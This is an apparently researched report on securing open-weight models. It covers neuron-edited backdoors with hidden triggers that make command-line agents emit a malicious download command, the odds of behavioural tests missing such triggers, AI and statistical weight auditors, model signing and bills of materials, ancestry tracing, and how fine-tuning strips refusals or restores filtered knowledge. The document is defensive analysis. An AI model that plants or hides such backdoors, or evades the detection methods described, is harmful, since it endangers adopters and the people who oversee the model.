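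In November, Zeng and colleagues showed that editing fewer than ten neurons can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. Each neuron computes one number from its input and adds a corresponding contribution to the model's calculation. A single layer can have more than 12,000 neurons, and some have almost no effect on normal text. The researchers rewrote a few of those, one for each fragment of a short command. The rewritten neurons stay nearly inactive until the trigger appears, and then each in turn pushes the model to write its fragment. The command can be short because it only has to download a longer script.

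With seven edited neurons, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line work, produced the full command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. The larger Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control, producing the command in 84% of triggered cases with six edited neurons and about 2,400 training examples. The tests checked the models' next-word predictions on recordings of earlier sessions, so these rates do not measure completed attacks. The edited versions of the larger model finished 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original, and the lower score alone would give an adopter no reason to be suspicious.

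Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code came up with the main idea behind this attack in February 2026, which suggests that inventing such attacks will require less and less human expertise.

### The limits of behavioural testing

Behavioural testing means giving a model many inputs and checking what it does. Suppose that a trigger appears in a share q of all prompts and that the backdoor works every time. If a tester draws n prompts at random, the probability that all of them miss the trigger is

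(1 − q)ⁿ

If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, the chance that 100,000 tests all miss it is (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A million tests still have a 37% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about three million. If the backdoor works only half the time, as in the HarmBench test, the tester needs twice as many tests. A service that answers ten million prompts a day would receive the trigger about ten times a day.

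Real triggers are usually harder to find than this, because attackers choose them so that they will not turn up in tests. The trigger in *BadEngram* was the string ZQV-7192. Even a tester who knew the format was three capital letters, a hyphen and four digits would have about 176 million combinations to try. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an agent that works perfectly until the date 2027-01-01 appears on its screen. A tester working in 2026 would miss the trigger unless a test contained that date.

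The tester must also recognise the bad behaviour. The theft of a password file is easy to spot if someone is watching network traffic, but a subtle flaw in a thousand lines of code may look like an ordinary mistake. In the guidance that Markovic describes, Microsoft and Nvidia conclude that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

Behavioural tests are still worthwhile for finding faults that appear often, such as weakened safeguards, but they are poor at finding a backdoor whose maker wanted to hide it. If compression has made a model comply with 1% of the harmful requests it used to refuse, testing it on 300 such requests has a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure.

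### Inspecting the weights

Adopters of an open-weight model can examine the weights directly, which customers of closed models can't do. This is easiest when they have the original to compare against. If the files are identical, nobody has altered the copy, and cryptographic signatures can make that check routine. If a repackager has fine-tuned the model, many weights will differ slightly. According to Zeng and colleagues, their backdoor stands out in such a comparison because it changes a few neurons a great deal. A backdoor added by fine-tuning, like ProjectDiscovery's, would probably blend in with the other small changes. Comparison doesn't help if the original is poisoned.

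An inspector without the original model to compare against has to look for patterns that seem wrong in themselves, and the edited neurons leave some. An edited neuron has to outweigh everything else in the model to force its fragment of the command, so its outgoing weights tend to be unusually large and to favour one fragment. Zeng and colleagues gave two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, up to two hours to audit each of 114 edited and 103 unedited models. Neither auditor was given the original model or the trigger. The researchers also built a simple statistical detector from five measurements of the neurons and tested it on 35 edited and 31 unedited models.

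| Inspector | Edited models it flagged | Edited models it called clean | Unedited models it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% |
| Statistical detector | 91% | 9% | 10% |

GPT-6 Astra performed worse than its row suggests. It gave no verdict on 99% of the unedited models, so it could flag a model but almost never clear one. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared most of the unedited models, but also cleared 47 of the edited ones.

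False alarms would be a serious problem for a hub that scanned every model. If 100 of a hub's 100,000 models contained this backdoor, the statistical detector would flag 91 of them at the rates in the table, along with about 9,700 harmless models. Someone would have to investigate more than a hundred flagged models for each real case. A detector with this error rate is more useful to an adopter that wants an additional check on a single model.

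The detection rates would also probably fall against a new attack. All the edited models were variants of three originals and had the same kind of backdoor. The detector was trained on examples of that backdoor, and an attacker who has read the study can try to avoid the patterns it detects. Still, the auditors found most of the edits without an original for comparison, and because hardly anyone inspects weights at present, even an imperfect check would make this attack harder to carry out undetected.

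Another approach is to examine a model's internal behaviour while it processes text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), published in February, provided the basis for a scanner that does this. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner uses three signs of how a trigger changes that behaviour, and that Microsoft claims a low false-alarm rate. This approach could help detect backdoors that leave no unusually large weights.

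Since neither testing nor inspection can prove that a model is clean, adopters also need to limit what it can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in an isolated environment with few permissions and asking a person to approve risky commands. These measures work whatever the trigger is, because the attack has to end in a command that somebody can block. They do not help much against a backdoor such as BadEngram, which only changes what the model writes.

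### Malicious models found on hubs

Researchers created all the weight backdoors described above. Most recorded real attacks instead involve files that run code. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code, including one that gave an outsider control of any computer that loaded it. A year later another company, ReversingLabs, found two models with deliberately damaged pickle files that Hugging Face's scanner had failed to flag. Some of these uploads may have been experiments by other researchers, and the number of uploads is not a measure of how many people loaded them.

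The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which also began with a malicious file, caused real damage but apparently did not alter the public models. If the intruder had replaced a popular model, adopters worldwide could have downloaded the altered copy from its usual page, under the real developer's name.

There appears to be no well-documented case of a criminal or a state harming an adopter through a backdoor hidden in a model's weights. This may be because attackers have easier methods, such as stolen passwords and malicious files. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the research group IAPS, observes that the most successful sabotage stays secret, since victims don't like to admit it and attackers have no reason to advertise it. A victim might also not know about it. If a backdoored agent leaked a company's credentials,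 investigators would see a login with a valid password and have little reason to suspect the model.

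## Signing, bills of materials and checks of origin

Checking whether someone has changed a model's files is much easier than checking whether the model is dangerous. An adopter needs only a short calculation and a trustworthy record of the original files, which model signing provides. A bill of materials also describes what went into the model. If there is no such record, or the adopter doubts it, they can use ancestry tests to look for signs of where the weights came from.

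### How model signing works

The main specification is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers all of a model's files together. It works as follows:

1. The publisher runs each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
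2. The publisher lists every file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only it should have.
4. The publisher puts the signature and manifest in a separate file next to the model, whose own files stay as they were.
5. The adopter checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. If any hash differs, the check fails.

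*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains why one signature should cover the whole manifest, the list of a model's files. If each file had its own signature, an adopter would have to collect and check them all, and the files could become inconsistent with one another. With a manifest, an adopter can still check only the files it uses.

CoSAI recommends checking the signature immediately after download and again just before loading the model, since someone could alter the files on the adopter's disk in between. It also recommends that developers sign the weights as soon as training ends, because an employee could tamper with them before publication.

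Repeated checks take time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some models exceed a terabyte and that the time needed to hash a model on a CPU grows in proportion to its size. It proposes hashing on the GPUs that run the model.

### Keys and online identities

Anyone who obtains a private key can sign a malicious model in the key owner's name. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious software updates carried the company's valid signature. OMS works with long-lived keys and company certificates, but its developers recommend a method that leaves no long-lived key to steal.

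That method uses Sigstore, an open-source signing system. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer logs in with an online identity and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the event in a public log that people can add to but not delete from. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing software, lists Google, GitHub and Microsoft accounts among the accepted identities. Someone who takes over a developer's account can still sign a model, but the developer can detect this by watching the log for entries they did not make, as the documentation advises.

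The adopter has to specify whose signature it expects and get the developer's correct identity from a source it already trusts. A "signed" badge is not enough, because the impostor account whose name differed from EleutherAI's by one letter could have validly signed its altered model under its own name.

### From one signature to a chain

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity:

- **Basic Artifact Integrity.** The developer signs the model as a sealed package, so an adopter can check who signed it and whether the files have changed.
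- **Signature Chaining and Lineage.** Each signed model also has a verifiable link to the models and other components it came from. A company that fine-tunes a signed model would sign the result and refer back to the original.
- **Structured Attestations, Model Provenance, and Policy Integration.** Developers sign detailed statements about how they trained and tested the model. An adopter's software can compare these with its own rules and, for example, reject any model trained on a dataset the adopter does not trust.

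Even at the highest level, the adopter relies on what the signer chose to state, and a developer can sign a false test score. CoSAI responds that adopters will then stop trusting that developer. The risk of losing that trust deters a large company, but only weakly deters an anonymous uploader who can open another account. What an adopter can check also depends on everyone else in the chain. If a supplier has only signed its files, even a customer with the most advanced system can check only that the files are intact.

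The CoSAI paper is guidance and, according to its copyright notice, is outside the formal standards process of OASIS Open, the consortium that hosts CoSAI. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) lists Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia among CoSAI's more than 40 partners.

### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One example is Meta's Llama 3.1, which users verify with Nvidia's certificate. This shows that Nvidia signed the files, but adopters need further evidence to confirm that they match Meta's originals.

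IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models and tells users which IBM identity to expect, though it calls the feature experimental. Red Hat signs packaged models it distributes. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* describes an older option that lets uploaders prove they made a particular change to a repository.

Google and its model hub Kaggle have tried to spare developers the extra work of signing models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity. This would make signing nearly universal on a hub that adopted it. However, an intruder who controlled the upload process could alter the files before the hub signed them. Such tampering is harder if developers sign models on their own machines.

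The signing of models has spread faster than the checking of signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto servers, found that operators still have to set up signature checks by hand. Red Hat ships a tool that verifies a model before the program that uses it starts. Without such a check, a server will load an altered model even if its developer signed the original.

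### Safe file formats

A signature does not make a file safe to open. If a developer signs a pickle file that contains malicious code, the signature is valid and the code still runs.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes that particular danger because its files contain no instructions to run. Each file begins with the length of a header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the numbers that make up those weights.

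The Safetensors format does not show who made a file, and anyone can change the numbers in the file. It also does not cover the separate code that comes with some models. CoSAI gives the example of an adopter whose policy forbids pickle files even when they have valid signatures. Many hubs offer the same model in both formats, so the adopter can download and verify only the Safetensors version.

### The G7 bill of materials

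An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets, software and suppliers behind a system, so an adopter can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects that system. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 minimum elements for such a list. The cyber security agencies of all seven countries and the European Commission took part.

| Group | Elements | Main contents |
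|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who compiled the list, when and with what tool, their signature, and which components contain or derive from others |
| System | 9 | Components, producer, version, intended use, and how data moves through the system |
| Models | 13 | Producer, version, file hash, licence, design, training methods, known limits and parent model |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, content, hash, sensitivity and licence |
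| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security contact information and known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results and operating measures such as uptime |

The elements are voluntary and "do not create requirements, standards, or legislation". The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), contrasts them with parallel duties under the EU's AI Act, which they could help companies meet. The elements supplement the ordinary minimum elements for software, which the American cyber security agency CISA and partner agencies updated in July 2026.

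The working group considered an AI system's level of autonomy relevant to security but left it out because countries may handle it differently. It also acknowledged that a list does little good unless the adopter connects it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

The bill of materials has two further weaknesses for open-weight models. Whoever compiles it may enter "unknown" for a model's hash if they don't have the file, and an adopter then cannot tell which copy it describes. It also has no specific element for recording how a model was compressed.

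A bill of materials can also be wrong. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told CSO Online (2026) that minimum elements "tell the buyer what the vendor says exists", not whether the system is sound.

Most model pages do not contain enough information for a full bill of materials. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the results of running an automatic generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness and the best scored 69. About 73% included a licence, but only 39% named a dataset.

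The generator used a scoring scheme from the security organisation OWASP, so these scores do not measure compliance with the G7 elements. They may also partly reflect flaws in the tool, since nearly every model scored exactly 40% for metadata, which is hard to explain by differences between publishers. The score depends only on whether fields are filled in, so a false entry raises it as much as a true one.

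### Inferring a model's ancestry

If the publisher has not named the parent model, an adopter can look for evidence in the weights. A fine-tuned model's weights, θ + Δ, are usually close to its parent's, θ. A simple comparison treats each model's weights as one long list and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (θ₁ · θ₂) / (|θ₁| |θ₂|)

The result is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If Δ is 5% as long as θ and points in an unrelated direction, the similarity is about 0.999. Two independent lists of a million random numbers centred on zero would typically score within about 0.001 of zero. Practical tools need more robust measures, because someone can reorder a layer's neurons so that the weights no longer line up, without changing how the model behaves.

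Other methods examine behaviour:

- *TokenPrint* (2026) puts 250 fixed knowledge questions to two models and compares the words that their later layers favour. The score is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of ten with six words in common would score 6/14, or 0.43.
- *Stemma* (2026) needs only the ability to send a model questions. It sorts the answers into a limited set of choices and tests whether the suspect model has inherited the parent's pattern of decisions.
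- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data. A model remembers later examples better than earlier ones. Because developers shuffle the data at random, an unrelated model should show no trace of that order. This can give strong statistical evidence, but only to someone who knows the order.
- *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal patterns associated with refusing requests. They survive compression, fine-tuning and merging, but weaken when someone deliberately removes the safeguards. The method is therefore least reliable for the thousands of models on Hugging Face whose makers have done exactly that.

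A developer can also put an identifying mark, or watermark, in a model before release. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this requires changing the model during training, so watermarks do not help with models already released without them.

Similarity between two models can come from shared training data as well as shared weights. *TokenPrint* therefore presents its method as a way to find likely relatives and does not claim that it establishes exact ancestry.

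### Nemotron and Qwen

In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), from the network company Cisco and the research company VAIL, tested two methods for tracing a model's ancestry on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Nvidia built some of these on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on weights it had trained itself. It had published their parentage, so the researchers could check the test results against its documents.

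Cisco's method compared each Nemotron model's weights with those of 183 other models and picked the 15 most similar models. VAIL's method compared the models' responses to fixed inputs and picked the 100 most similar models from a catalogue of 1,159. The researchers then calculated what share of the selected models were Qwen models. If ancestry made no difference, that share should be close to Qwen's share of the whole catalogue.

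| Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours by weights | Qwen share of neighbours by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Built on Nvidia's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Built on Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the documented order. When the researchers randomly shuffled the group labels 100,000 times, at most one shuffle with either method produced an order as strong as the real one. This test somewhat overstates the certainty because several of the models are close variants of one another.

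Nvidia's own models were closer than average to Qwen in behaviour but not in weights. This may be because Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training text. Chang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as the different catalogues.

The results are averages and would not let a regulator classify a single model with confidence. When models were compared by behaviour, Qwen models made up 0% to 54% of the neighbours of individual models built on Qwen, and 1% to 38% of the neighbours of those built on Nvidia's own weights. The second range falls entirely within the first. Cisco and VAIL also tested their own products, on a case where they already knew the answer. Detecting a hidden relationship between obscure models would be a harder test.

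The documents alone show the problem with a rule based on the publisher's country. A rule against models from Chinese publishers would allow the Nvidia models built on Qwen but forbid a ministry to run Qwen on an isolated server that Alibaba cannot access.

Chang and colleagues argue that the evidence a government seeks should match its concern. If it fears that a foreign company could read its data or shut down a service, it needs to know who hosts and updates the model. If it fears hidden behaviour in the weights, it needs a record of the model's ancestry and the results of security tests, because a derived model may or may not inherit a particular flaw. The publisher's nationality matters directly for sanctions or for a policy of supporting domestic industry.

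To write a rule based on ancestry, lawmakers would have to decide whether training a model on text generated by Qwen makes that model Chinese. Cisco's definition currently excludes that case but includes formal distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. A similarity score could justify asking the publisher for documents, but the researchers do not consider it proof that one model descends from another.

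### Following a compressed copy back to its source

Suppose a developer publishes a signed model in Safetensors. A small company fine-tunes it to summarise medical letters and publishes the result. A volunteer compresses that version to four bits per weight in the GGUF format, and names both earlier models on the new file's page. A hospital then downloads the volunteer's file.

| Link | What the hospital can check | What stays unknown |
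|---|---|---|
| Developer to signed original | The developer's signature on the original files | Whether the original has a backdoor |
| Original to fine-tuned model | The company's signature, if there is one, and whether the weights resemble the original's | What the fine-tuning taught the model |
| Fine-tuned model to compressed file | Whether compressing the model again gives the same file, if the volunteer recorded enough detail | Otherwise, whether the volunteer changed anything else |
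| Compressed file to hospital | The volunteer's signature, if there is one | Whether the volunteer is honest |

The developer's signature cannot verify the hospital's file, because both fine-tuning and compression change the hashes. The hospital can download the original and confirm that it is genuine, but this does not show that the file it intends to use was made from that original.

Repeating the fine-tuning would require the company's training data, and even then small differences in hardware would probably produce different weights. An ancestry test can support the claim that the model came from the original, but a small malicious change would hardly affect the similarity it measures. If the company had published its changes as an adapter, the hospital could at least add it to the verified original and would then need to examine only the adapter.

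Compression should be easier to check, since it needs no training. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether someone could recreate the compressed files exactly. For 148, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were available, at least from the named parent model. None had a full record of how the publisher built the compression program, and the GGUF format has no field for it.

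These details matter because processors round differently. To calculate a × b + c, some round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. A tiny difference can change the scale the program chooses for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers. Two honest people can therefore compress the same model and get different files.

Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories, all from one publisher. Using only the information on the model pages, they recreated one of the eight files and none of the four in the popular four-bit format. After they matched the publisher's precision for each part of the model and the program's rounding setting, seven of the eight came out identical on a standard PC processor. They also needed the publisher's calibration file, which records which weights matter most. When they recalculated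 that file for one model from the same text, 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the compressed model file changed.

Accepting files that are merely similar would not solve the problem. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights, roughly ten times the share changed in *BadEngram*, could not be distinguished from ordinary rounding differences. A targeted edit went undetected.

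One proposal is that whoever compresses a model should sign a list of everything that went into it, including the settings and the hashes of the weights and calibration file. Anyone could then repeat the process and compare the results. In the main experiment, one compiler setting made the files identical on both types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality.

Until publishers do this, the hospital's best option is to download the fine-tuned model from the company, check any signature, and compress the model on its own computers instead of relying on the volunteer's copy. It should then test the compressed version, because an attacker can design a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after honest compression. Liu and Tsai exclude that attack from their method, since recreating the file would only reproduce the bad behaviour.

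### What a signature proves

If the signing key or account was secure, a valid signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. This rules out tampering by an intruder at the hub, and investigators know whom to ask if something goes wrong.

A valid signature does not prove that a model is safe. If a developer unknowingly signs a model that contains a backdoor, every later check of that signature will succeed. The signature will also remain valid if the developer discovers the fault and publishes a corrected version, so an adopter can verify an old copy without learning that it needs replacing.

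## Safeguards that stay in the weights after release

Developers can make an open-weight model safer only before they publish it. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, so lasting protection has to be in the weights. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or they can keep it from learning how to fulfill them. Teaching a model a missing ability usually takes an attacker more work than removing its refusals.

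### How refusals hold up

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests late in training, after the models have learned nearly everything they know. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested how well those refusals survive tampering in 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each model, trying 40 combinations of settings for each kind. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a badly damaged model is of little use to a criminal even if it agrees to every request.

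An automatic grader then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it. Hardening helped against some attacks, but no model withstood all nine.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If refusals can be removed this easily, a developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered versions.

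The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms typical of the unwanted subject, and accepted about 92% of the main training documents without further checks. A small AI classifier then checked the rest and selected which to discard. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the first stage had flagged, including many harmless ones.

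They measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

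The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the safeguards added after training. This matters because adopters often fine-tune models for harmless reasons.

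Filtering has some clear limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for instance through a search tool. One of the later safeguards, circuit breaking, helped against this, but nothing the team tried withstood a supplied document combined with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the document may not need the model much.
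- It seems to work for specialised knowledge and not for attitudes. Models trained without toxic text have not proved reliably harder to turn toxic.
- Hacking is a poor fit, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list this as an unsolved problem. It is an awkward one, since the best measurements of what open-weight models can do for attackers concern hacking.

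A light filter may also achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. It found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without that cut.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Filtering requires training a model from scratch, so developers would much prefer a method that works on a finished one. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge of a subject after training. A common one, RMU, trains the model further on two sets of text. When the model processes text on the unwanted subject, the training pushes its internal calculations towards a random direction, so that it can no longer handle the subject coherently. The training keeps those calculations as they were for all other text. Circuit breaking similarly diverts the calculations that harmful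 material triggers.

The knowledge tends to come back quickly. One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues take from earlier research, is that late training leaves the knowledge in place under a thin "wrapper" that a little more fine-tuning removes.

Tamper-resistant training takes the attack into account in advance. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

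L(θ) + λ · H(A(θ))

where L is the model's error on ordinary tasks, A(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, H measures how harmful that attacked model is, and λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for protection. The weak point is A. Developers can simulate only a few kinds of attack, and a real attacker is free to choose another.

UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, written when the Deep Ignorance results were new, concluded that people could undo the existing methods of this kind "using just dozens of training examples in a matter of minutes". Casper and colleagues are slightly more positive, noting that inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best result under outside testing is several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage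 the model's general knowledge and fluency. The gap between inventors' and outsiders' results is a good reason to discount any developer's own claim of tamper resistance.

### Results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 improve on filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases on a subject as well as whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, which had 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo this as to undo RMU.

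Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, published in November, went further and trained models against the subject from the start. They first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the wrong direction on some of the removed text:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ; ordinary text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L(θ; medical text)

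Here ∇L is the direction in which the model's prediction error grows fastest, η is the step size, and c was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. Ordinary steps make the model better at predicting normal text, and suppression steps make it worse at predicting medical text.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model that had never had anything removed.

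| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it, 113 million weights | Tokens needed to undo it, 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

The advantage of suppression over plain document filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, with little damage to general ability. If that trend continued, very large models might become hard to tamper with. But the largest model tested is tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that the method works on a dangerous subject. Also, 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's training data.

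These figures are also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Both studies tested filtering, but they used different tests to measure it. A model can get better at predicting the next word of a medical paper partly by learning the style, but it needs facts to answer hard questions about biology. Glarou and Jaggi saw a hint of this, since their suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones on medical questions after catching up at predicting papers. A claim that a safeguard "survives n tokens" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

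### The price of undoing a safeguard

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study with several UK AISI researchers, estimates that an attacker who already has suitable text could reverse the Deep Ignorance safeguard with less than $100 of rented computing.

Their own experiments used protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as language models learn from text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and left proteins from viruses out of the training data. This hurt larger models' performance on viral proteins more than smaller models', but barely changed performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost ability. It took more computing for larger models, but cost at most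 about $80. The researchers measured the models' skill at prediction and did not test whether anyone could use it to do harm.

If suppression multiplied the cost of a $100 attack by 20, as in the largest DETER model, the computing would still cost only $2,000. The best hope for filtering is probably that the data an attacker needs is hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to create, and an attacker would need more sensitive material than that. Protein models lack this protection because most of the relevant sequences are public. But the protein models learned little about a virus family missing from their training data by training on other families, so restricting access to the most dangerous sequences might work.

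Even an expensive attack has to succeed only once, because other people can use the resulting copy of the model. If an attack cost $200,000 and a thousand people used the copy, the cost would be $200 per user, and most of them would need no skill beyond downloading a file.

### Worst-case testing

A determined attacker can probably undo any current safeguard, so a developer needs to know how dangerous its model would be without safeguards. In worst-case testing, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to be as harmful as possible and measures the result in private before deciding whether to release the original model.

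OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring the model up to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also wanted to know whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

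The researchers first trained away almost all of the model's refusals without harming its abilities. They then trained one version to do better at biology using a web browser, and another at hacking exercises.

In biology, the training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The trained model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, on most of the company's own tests. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. In hacking, the extra training made almost no difference. The original model had never refused those tasks, and it failed mostly through basic errors such as mismanaging time or giving up too early. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through any of the simulated networks without hints.

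OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, and the company published it.

The comparison with other open-weight models is the weaker part of the study. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models for harm, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. The differences were also small and noisy. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3, while *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. Wallace and colleagues also warn that, as the baseline rises, a series of small steps can still lead to a dangerous model.

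In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged itself by its own framework, against a shifting standard and without external oversight. SecureBio's involvement only partly addresses this objection, because OpenAI still made the decision. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

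The finding about hacking is also out of date. gpt-oss was limited by general clumsiness, and this problem is largely gone in newer models. In 2026, for example, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network. Each new model needs its own worst-case test, because a result applies only to the model tested and the time of the test.

Experts now broadly agree that assessing an open-weight model should include malicious fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this step as necessary, but calls it unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Although one working attack is enough to show that a model is dangerous, a developer can't show that it is safe by failing to find one.

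### Methods at each stage of a model's life

Casper and colleagues sort the available methods into five stages and list 16 unsolved problems across them. They also read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 to see which methods the developers mentioned.

| Stage | Method | State of the method | Reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filtering | Works for specialised knowledge, at a modest cost to undo | 6 of 10 |
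| Training | Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Outsiders undo it within several hundred steps | 0 of 10 |
| Evaluation | Worst-case testing | Usable now, without an agreed procedure | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Deployment | Release in stages | Trials with limited access are practical, while technical forms of partial release are experimental | 0 of 10 |
| After release | Tracing copies and their ancestry | Helps investigators but does not prevent misuse | 0 of 10 |

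A developer may use a method without mentioning it, and two of the six reports had at most three sentences on filtering. Still, an outsider would have found almost nothing about how these companies had prepared for tampering.

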